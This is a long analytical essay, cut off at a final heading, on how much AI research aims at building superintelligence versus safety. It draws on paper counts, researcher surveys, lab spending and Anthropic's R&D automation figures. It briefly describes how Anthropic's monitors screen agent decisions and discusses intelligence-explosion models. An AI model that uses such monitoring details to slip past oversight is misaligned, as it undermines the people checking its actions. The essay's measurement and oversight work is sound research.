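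Nobody seems to have published a count of how often "AGI" or "superintelligence" has appeared in research abstracts over the years. The safety keywords that Roytburg and Miller print include "existential risk", "shutdown problem" and "oracle AI", but not "AGI" or "superintelligence". The best available evidence is small in scale. For example, no accepted title at the ICLR workshop on self-improving AI contained "superintelligence". Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, so their corpus would not have included the workshop's 110 papers even if it had taken place a year earlier.

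Counting how often papers use the word "superintelligence" would be easy, but the count would mix together people who are trying to build it, people who worry about it and people who think the idea is nonsense.

### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers on generative AI from five companies and six leading American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

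| Company | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies but received far fewer citations per paper, 22 against 78. Anyone who only counts papers will therefore understate how much company research shapes the field. The data are also incomplete. OpenAlex, the public database behind most of the study, contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect them from the company's website. They did not do this for Meta, and they say they have probably underestimated the companies' influence.

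By their count, 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. They still complained that the companies studied models in isolation, partly because of a preoccupation with existential risk, and they wanted more research on what happens after people start using a product. Their definition of safety research covers both papers about factual errors in chatbots and papers about loss of control.

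The share of papers on safety doesn't establish that these companies spend a sixth of their research effort on it, because they may publish a larger share of their safety work than of their other work. A lab with 1,000 projects, 50 of them on safety, might publish 25 of the safety projects, because they make it look responsible and reveal little, but only 130 of the other 950. Safety would then account for 25 of its 155 papers, or 16 percent, but only 5 percent of its projects. An outsider looking only at the papers couldn't distinguish this lab from one that published everything and devoted 16 percent of its projects to safety.

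There is good evidence that companies hold back commercially sensitive work. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. A count over several years would still include embargoed papers, but a review can block a paper permanently. Strauss and colleagues found that public papers declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the reasons include competition and DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini models.

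Companies also leave information out of the documents they publish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or training time for several of their most expensive systems. A company's long report on a new model would count as a publication even if it didn't explain how to make the model.

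The share of conference papers with an author from industry has also fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, according to Coakley and colleagues. They suggest that as AI has become more profitable, companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that the papers still coming from industry may be essentially academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar pattern for funding, with industry's share rising from under 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020 and slipping since. The study also found that big technology companies now depend less on the top conferences to get citations. Some company research is therefore public but missing from conference counts.

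*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* instead looked at what the labs post on their own websites, using a language model to judge from each title whether the item was about safety. It covered only 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic, compared with 233 papers from DeepMind. It warns readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. DeepMind's share of safety papers is probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time, while the other two collections partly reflect what the companies wanted visitors to see.

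A company's name on a paper can also overstate its part in the work, since lab researchers often advise people elsewhere or write papers with them. In the count of three conferences, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers but led only 42. The totals of 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic also include every paper the company appears on, whether or not it led the work.

### How much secrecy can hide

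The number of safety papers rose 38-fold while the total number of papers nearly tripled. Labs keeping their other work secret cannot explain this growth, because that would have raised safety's share of papers without raising the number of safety papers.

Little university research on superintelligence can be secret, because academics have every reason to publish. Agent foundations makes up 0.05 percent of papers in two counts, most likely because few academics work on it. Counts of papers can easily miss researchers who write for blogs and forums, but their posts are public and someone could count them.

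Counting papers gives a minimum for how much work companies are doing to build superintelligence, but almost no information about the maximum. OpenAI could have 50 people or 1,000 developing its automated AI researcher and publish the same handful of papers. Labs could also be keeping safety research on much smarter systems private because it would reveal what their next models can do. The safety figures are therefore a minimum too, though companies have an interest in publicising safety work that doesn't give secrets away.

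Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, though the frontier labs have stopped reporting theirs. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, which has kept rising.

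## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

People who survey AI researchers have nearly always asked when very capable machines will arrive and how much harm they might do. They have hardly ever asked what the respondents themselves work on, though they could ask directly whether it is superintelligence.

Researchers' opinions about superintelligence are a poor measure of how much research is about it, because most of a field could worry about superintelligence while almost nobody researched it, or be skeptical of it while a few hundred people were building it.

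### From Michie to Müller and Bostrom

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Michie's poll as a forerunner of their own. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

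Müller and Bostrom next asked how likely it was that superintelligence, a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would exist within 30 years of human-level AI. The median answer was 75 percent, but that figure depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended a conference on AGI gave a median of 90 percent, and the most-cited AI authors gave 50 percent. Response rates were 65 percent for the AGI group, 29 percent for the most-cited authors and 10 percent for a Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had also hosted the AGI conference, so its attendees knew who was asking.

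Müller and Bostrom discuss research effort only in their introduction. They write that a "small minority" wanted to pursue general AI directly and that for most research it was a distant guiding idea. They give no number, and their poll did not ask respondents for one.

The poll also suggests that a question about effort would have been hard to answer at the time. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science, while 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, the method behind every current frontier model. Many people whose work now looks like an early part of building high-level machine intelligence would not have described it that way.

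### Language researchers in 2022

Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows also asked only for a date. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, what their field ought to care about. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who met that criterion.

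Fifty-eight percent of respondents agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for language researchers, and 57 percent thought that recent large models were significant steps toward it. These figures include people who agreed only weakly and leave out those who declined to take a side. Michael and colleagues deliberately did not define AGI, so respondents who agreed may have had quite different machines in mind.

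The 58 percent endorsed what amounts to the study of AGI, which does not mean that they studied it themselves or thought anyone should build it. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents about their own work, using a list of subfields based on the tracks of recent conferences. Thirty-nine percent chose machine learning for language processing, 31 percent interpretability and analysis, and 26 percent translation and multilingual work. The list did not include AGI because the conferences had no track for it, so the survey could not show whether any of the respondents who called the subject a priority worked on it.

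Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They expected 47 percent to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but only 17 percent did. Researchers can be badly wrong about what their own field believes, so there is good reason to distrust an individual's claim that "nobody" or "everybody" in AI takes superintelligence seriously.

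### How much priority safety research should get

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led four surveys of people who publish at top AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest, from October 2023. They got answers from 2,778 authors, 15 percent of those they contacted.

Grace and colleagues used the same phrase as Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence, but defined it much more strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is close to superintelligence. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. They do not know why the answers are about 70 years apart, and the gap is a strong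 reason not to rely on either date.

Good argued that AI doing nearly all research would set off rapid acceleration, or an intelligence explosion. The median respondent saw an "even chance" that this argument was broadly correct.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present, defining it as work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI rather than make it more capable. Seventy percent wanted it prioritised more, up from 49 percent in 2016. But this definition also covers research on biased or unreliable systems, so the 70 percent were not necessarily asking for more safety work on superintelligence.

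For the other, more relevant question, Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This could explain much of the pattern in published papers, since researchers can sincerely rate a problem as important and hard but leave it for later.

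The closest any of these surveys came to measuring effort was a question about how much respondents had thought about machines smarter than people. Only 7.6 percent had thought extensively about when such machines might arrive, and 10.3 percent about their social impacts. The highest possible answer to the second question was "a great deal", with the example that the subject had been "a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts treats the 10.3 percent as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. The true share is probably well below that, since many people have a particular interest that they never research. The figure does not limit the share of respondents who work on building such machines, because an engineer can make models more capable without thinking about when they will surpass people.

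Grace's team ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier, to 2042. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen from 5 to 10 percent. Seventy-two percent wanted more safety research.

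That last figure barely changed, although safety's share of conference papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 by Silva and Oduro's count. Respondents either hadn't noticed the growth or thought it was still far from enough.

### One worry at a time

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, thought that questions about extinction had distorted the picture of AI researchers' views. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, the largest survey of AI researchers they knew of. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand.

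In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, such as high-stakes decisions by AI systems that might not share people's interests. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent). One respondent worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence.

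This conclusion goes further than the survey question supports, because someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in 2050 may still name deepfakes, which are already here. Grace's respondents answered in much the same way. Eighty-six percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list, and a majority of the same sample put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5 percent or more. The results of the two surveys are closer to each other than the views of the researchers who ran them.

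The London result is probably a better guide to what is on researchers' minds during an ordinary week, but it measures their worries rather than their research topics. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how far respondents' jobs involved AI, and 75 percent answered "mostly", but that answer could come from a researcher trying to automate AI research or from one who uses machine learning to sort X-rays.

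### Should anyone aim at AGI directly?

In 2025 the AAAI surveyed its members, and 475 replied. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

Newport and other sceptics could take this as support. If most researchers doubt that larger models lead to AGI, most presumably don't think that people who enlarge models are working toward superintelligence. But researchers can doubt that route and still pursue another, as Silver's company does.

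In the AAAI survey, 77 percent of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. The other 23 percent, about 109 of 475 people, chose the direct pursuit. That is a larger group than the small minority Müller and Bostrom described in their introduction. No other survey covered here came closer to asking whether researchers should work on building AGI. The answers show what respondents think the field should put first, but some of those who chose AGI may work on something unrelated, such as traffic forecasting. The question also treated the two goals as alternatives, although a person could want AGI and want its risks to be acceptable.

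The news site Cybernews ran a more recent and much smaller survey, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in Romanian. It questioned 103 people who had written AI papers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Fifty-two percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26 percent thought present methods might be enough, and 19 percent thought they were enough. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points even if the sample were random.

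Cybernews asked about superintelligence by name, defining it as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6 percent said it already existed, and 21 percent expected it in six to ten years. Another question found that 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself recursively, and a further 21 percent expected this within two years. Playtech reports that almost four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping.

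Forecasting panels have the same limits when used as evidence about effort. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted when AGI would arrive and how much AI would change society by 2040. Their earlier answers varied widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in 2025 gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. OpenAI's models have since solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

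### Who answers

| Survey | Carried out | Answers analysed (response rate) | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 (31%) | Expected dates and consequences |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 (about 5% of eligible authors) | What language researchers think their field should care about |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Expected dates, risks and the priority of safety research |
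| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (4%) | Which worry comes first |
| Grace's fourth survey | December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | The same as in 2023 |
| AAAI members | 2025 | 475 | Views on scaling and on pursuing AGI |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | Expected dates and views on self-improvement |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3 percent of the 99,516 invitations, which is close to the figure AI Impacts uses when it compares the two surveys.

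Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In Grace's 2023 survey 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and 70 percent of those who got the question wanted more priority for safety research:

0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105

The share of people contacted for the survey who hold that view could be anywhere from 10.5 percent, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 95.5 percent, if every one agreed.

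Neither extreme is likely, and Grace's team did more than most to narrow the range. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people could not easily decline because they disliked questions about extinction. The team paid respondents, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable was 5 percent, the same as for everyone else, so safety enthusiasts can't have produced the headline figure.

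Critics have objected to the questions as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the team framed its question about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argued that asking experts for a probability of disaster hides how uncertain and divided they are. The survey team asked its question in several ways, which helps because the 2023 medians were always 5 or 10 percent. But varying the wording doesn't help with researchers who find the whole question meaningless.

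Another kind of selection distorts measures of effort more. Grace's team finds respondents through published papers, and Portfolio reports the team's view that the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier labs, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited through preprints, and 77 percent of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Of the language researchers surveyed, 73 percent were academics. A survey of authors, like a count of papers, therefore tends to miss the people most likely to be building superintelligence.

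### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would worsen the other risks by speeding everything up. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

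The 80 percent figure describes the 25 people who took part, out of 182 invited, and may not hold for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made in a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Someone who considers the subject silly is unlikely to have written a paper on it, attended the workshops or set aside an hour to discuss it, so the sample probably underrepresents such people.

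Field and colleagues wanted to learn why researchers expect what they do, and 25 long conversations are a good way to find out. They deliberately included people who disagreed, and they don't claim to have found a consensus.

The interviews are also the best available evidence on how people talk about the subject at work. Every participant at a frontier lab said that people inside the company regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that the company encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that the leaders raised worries about it themselves. The academics' accounts were quite different. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem. Another participant said that anyone who brought it up in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Bostrom complained of a "crackpot factor" in 2014, and it seems to have persisted in universities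 but disappeared from the labs.

Lab researchers mostly thought that the path to automated AI research was clear and that incremental improvements would be enough. Academics' views varied more, and several expected large obstacles that would need new ideas. Lab staff attributed the difference to experience, saying they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptical participants said labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

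Participants at the labs mentioned another cause, that strong believers tend to leave universities and join frontier labs. This matters more for measuring effort because, if they are right, the people most interested in building superintelligence are moving to places that publish less of their work. Conference papers and surveys of authors will then both understate how many there are.

Even inside the labs, people talk about superintelligence more than they work on it. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that superintelligence is the main concern for many researchers, but that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, while a fifth expected labs to release them. If the first group is right, outsiders will find it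 harder to tell how far the work has gone.

The interviews contain very little about China. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that companies there were focused on applications and wanted to use AI to make money. That is one person's impression, and Tencent and ByteDance were both involved in ICLR's workshop on self-improving AI a few months later.

### The employees' letter

Concern inside the companies is much more widespread than a few interviews could show. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

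People rarely ask their government to help slow down their own industry, and some signers may have risked their careers. The letter is good evidence that many insiders take automated AI research seriously enough to want a way to slow it down. It is weak evidence of how many of them work on it, because recruiters, lawyers and engineers who build data pipelines can all sign, and researchers trying to automate AI development may have signed or refused.

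Signatures also do not measure safety work. Even if all 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's count had signed, more than 700 signatories would still have worked on something else or for another company.

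## Where labs put their staff, money and computing power

Signing a statement or answering a survey takes little effort, but computing power is scarce and expensive, so a lab's budget is a better guide to its aims. A company that is trying to build superintelligence should put more of its resources into research than into serving customers. If it also fears losing control of what it builds, its safety researchers should get a large share of those resources. Outsiders could check very little of this until autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and published its accounts. Most of the reliable figures therefore come from Anthropic.

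### How many people build frontier models

Anthropic had around 40 employees in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. By the end of September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to the company's filing, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 2026 figure includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

Figures for the other companies are rougher. The four companies in Glass.ai's count had more than 11,000 employees in total in early 2026, again in all kinds of jobs. CNBC reported that Meta's superintelligence division had just under 3,000 people after the company cut about 600 jobs there in October 2025, but the division also makes products. Safe Superintelligence had only about 50 people in mid-2026 but had raised about $8 billion, or roughly $160 million per person, so its head count is a poor measure of its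 resources.

The best-informed figure for researchers alone is also the least precise. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that frontier companies employ "thousands" of researchers, but they don't break the number down by company. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Several of them are in a position to know, although they signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη*, 2026).

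Even 5,000 frontier researchers would be a small part of the field. O'Donovan's team found nearly 100,000 AI preprint authors to contact, and 5,000 is about a twentieth of that number. Building superintelligence would therefore be a minority activity by headcount, even if every researcher at every frontier lab worked on it.

### What Anthropic spends on research

In a chart by R&D World, Anthropic's research and development budget for the first half of 2026 is $9.74 billion, more than the ongoing research spending of Merck, Eli Lilly or Johnson & Johnson. Most of the budget went to computing power. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, compares the company's computing costs with those of a year earlier.

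| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic reported the first two rows. Tom's Hardware estimated the cost of free access and subtracted both kinds of serving from the total:

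8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = 5.93

About two thirds of Anthropic's computing budget therefore went into training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share was about half. Internal use is a loose category that could include both debugging the next model with Claude and drafting a contract for the legal department. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

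The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, most of it on research and development. Only a small part of the research money went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments and unreleased models.

Work on building stronger models is hard to measure from outside because experiments, unlike final training runs, usually don't leave a visible product. A researcher who tests forty ways of teaching a model to plan experiments, and drops thirty-nine of them, has used a lot of computing power and may have nothing to publish. If Epoch's estimate still holds, an outsider who adds up the training costs of released models will miss most of this work.

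OpenAI's overall finances are public only through a leaked audited statement, which came out through the journalist Ed Zitron and was verified by the Financial Times. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, the statement shows that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI spent 2.6 times its revenue, so it is clearly investing in something beyond its current products, but these totals don't separate research from the cost of running ChatGPT.

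Anthropic's filing describes a future "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. This is close to a definition of superintelligence, though it doesn't use the word. Thezvi reads the filing as a plan for recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Anthropic's spending roughly fits such a plan.

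A company that only wanted to sell the best chatbot would also put most of its computing power into making better models. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, because new models drive customer usage and revenue. Its revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. The accounts are good evidence of how Anthropic uses most of its computing power, but not of what its managers expect the models to become.

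### Superalignment and the 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided close to this much and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

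In October 2024 OpenAI also shut its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

Closing a team does not necessarily end its research, and OpenAI can fairly say that researchers across the company still work on alignment. But outsiders cannot check what resources these researchers get now that they are spread among other teams, whereas anyone could have asked whether the Superalignment team was getting its 20 percent.

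The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year, as Anthropic's spending on it did between 2024 and 2025 according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. After three years it has 27 times as much, and a fifth of the original amount is

20% / 27 ≈ 0.7%

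of the new total. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still given superintelligence safety less than a hundredth of its computing power by 2026.

### What safety gets now

Anthropic is the only lab discussed here that has published a recent figure of this kind. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12 percent for the part of that research that AI systems drove.

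If that week was typical, and if Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion covers about the same work as Anthropic's category, safety received some $360 million worth of computing power in half a year:

0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $0.36 billion

That would be far more than any academic safety group could afford, but about a sixteenth of what the rest of Anthropic's research received.

Anthropic describes the shares as conservative estimates and cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That caution is a reasonable defence for theory, since a mathematician looking for a proof that a system will stay honest needs little computing power, while one large training run can use more than many safety projects put together. It is a weaker defence for experimental work, because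 the Superalignment team complained that it couldn't get enough computing power.

Anthropic chose the week the figure covers and decided what counted as safety. That category presumably includes much work on today's models, such as stopping Claude from helping with cyberattacks, so the share for systems smarter than people must be smaller, by an unknown amount. Anthropic's draft filing doesn't disclose how much money the company spends on safety research. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that safety competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investment are unclear.

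The 6 percent is about twice the 3 percent of staff that Glass.ai classed as safety workers at four companies. The two numbers measure different things at different companies, but both are far below the 20 percent that OpenAI promised and cover much more than work on superintelligence. This evidence suggests that the labs put much more effort into building AI than into safety, even as they define it themselves.

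### Why counting people has become misleading

Headcount is no longer even a rough measure of how much research the frontier labs do. McAleese and Glass.ai both assumed that it was, which was reasonable in 2022.

In September 2026 Anthropic published three measures that it wants frontier labs to report: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first measure, it built an "R&D Automation Index" by rating the work described in internal records, including Slack messages, on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

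The share of measured work at AL4 rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent by August 2026. By then, more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six per Anthropic employee.

The share of work led by AI rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, but this does not measure how much that work contributes to better models. If people kept the hardest decisions for themselves, AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and contribute much less than a quarter of the progress. Anthropic also measured this share itself and, according to Business Today, acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

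Counts of code are even less reliable. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports from the filing that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures don't mean that 5,300 people now do the work of more than 200,000.

An outside assessment suggests a much smaller effect. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, spent part of the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.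 So a 45-fold increase in code has accompanied roughly a doubling of the pace. Either much of the extra code matters little, or something other than writing code, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

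If a lab's research doubled in speed while its staff stayed the same, a head count would show no growth in work on building AI. OpenAI has changed in a similar way. InfoCom reports that about 70 percent of OpenAI's researchers use four or more AI agents.

Automation affects counts of safety work too. Safety's share of the AI-driven research was twice its share of the total, possibly because the total includes huge training runs that agents don't carry out. A safety team of 40 with thousands of agents may do far more work than McAleese's figure of 40 FTEs suggests. People also have to watch the agents, but their part in this oversight is very small compared with the activity it covers. In August Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about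 50 to humans.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen if AI could do all the work of an expert AI researcher. They start from the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) that OpenAI can generate, which they put at around ten trillion a day. They then need the number of tokens in a day of research. On an earlier set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

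10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Because the number of tokens per working day could easily be ten times higher or lower, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. They compare this with the thousands of people whom frontier companies employ now.

The estimate rests on generous assumptions. An AI as good as a top researcher would have to cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers. The count would also shrink if models reasoned at greater length, because each AI researcher would use more tokens per day. Chan and colleagues state the assumption about running costs and allow for the uncertainty about tokens. Even the lower end of their range would be hundreds of times the present workforce.

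Whether millions of AI researchers would produce much faster progress is a separate matter. The paper uses a model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps, while β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so Chan and colleagues take E to be proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger. Economists express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with r = 1 as the dividing line.

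An earlier study, by Ho and Whitfill, estimated the two exponents from the history of three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

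and progress by then is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

There are good reasons to distrust the 17-month figure. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1, where there is no acceleration. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting published authors, which has the same problems as counting papers at secretive companies. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some apparent software progress may be due to more chips, which would make r too high. But their estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low.

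The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, because twenty million researchers would have to wait for their results. But researchers may learn to extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do to some extent. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way, and the labs hold most of the data that could settle the question.

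### What labs could be made to disclose

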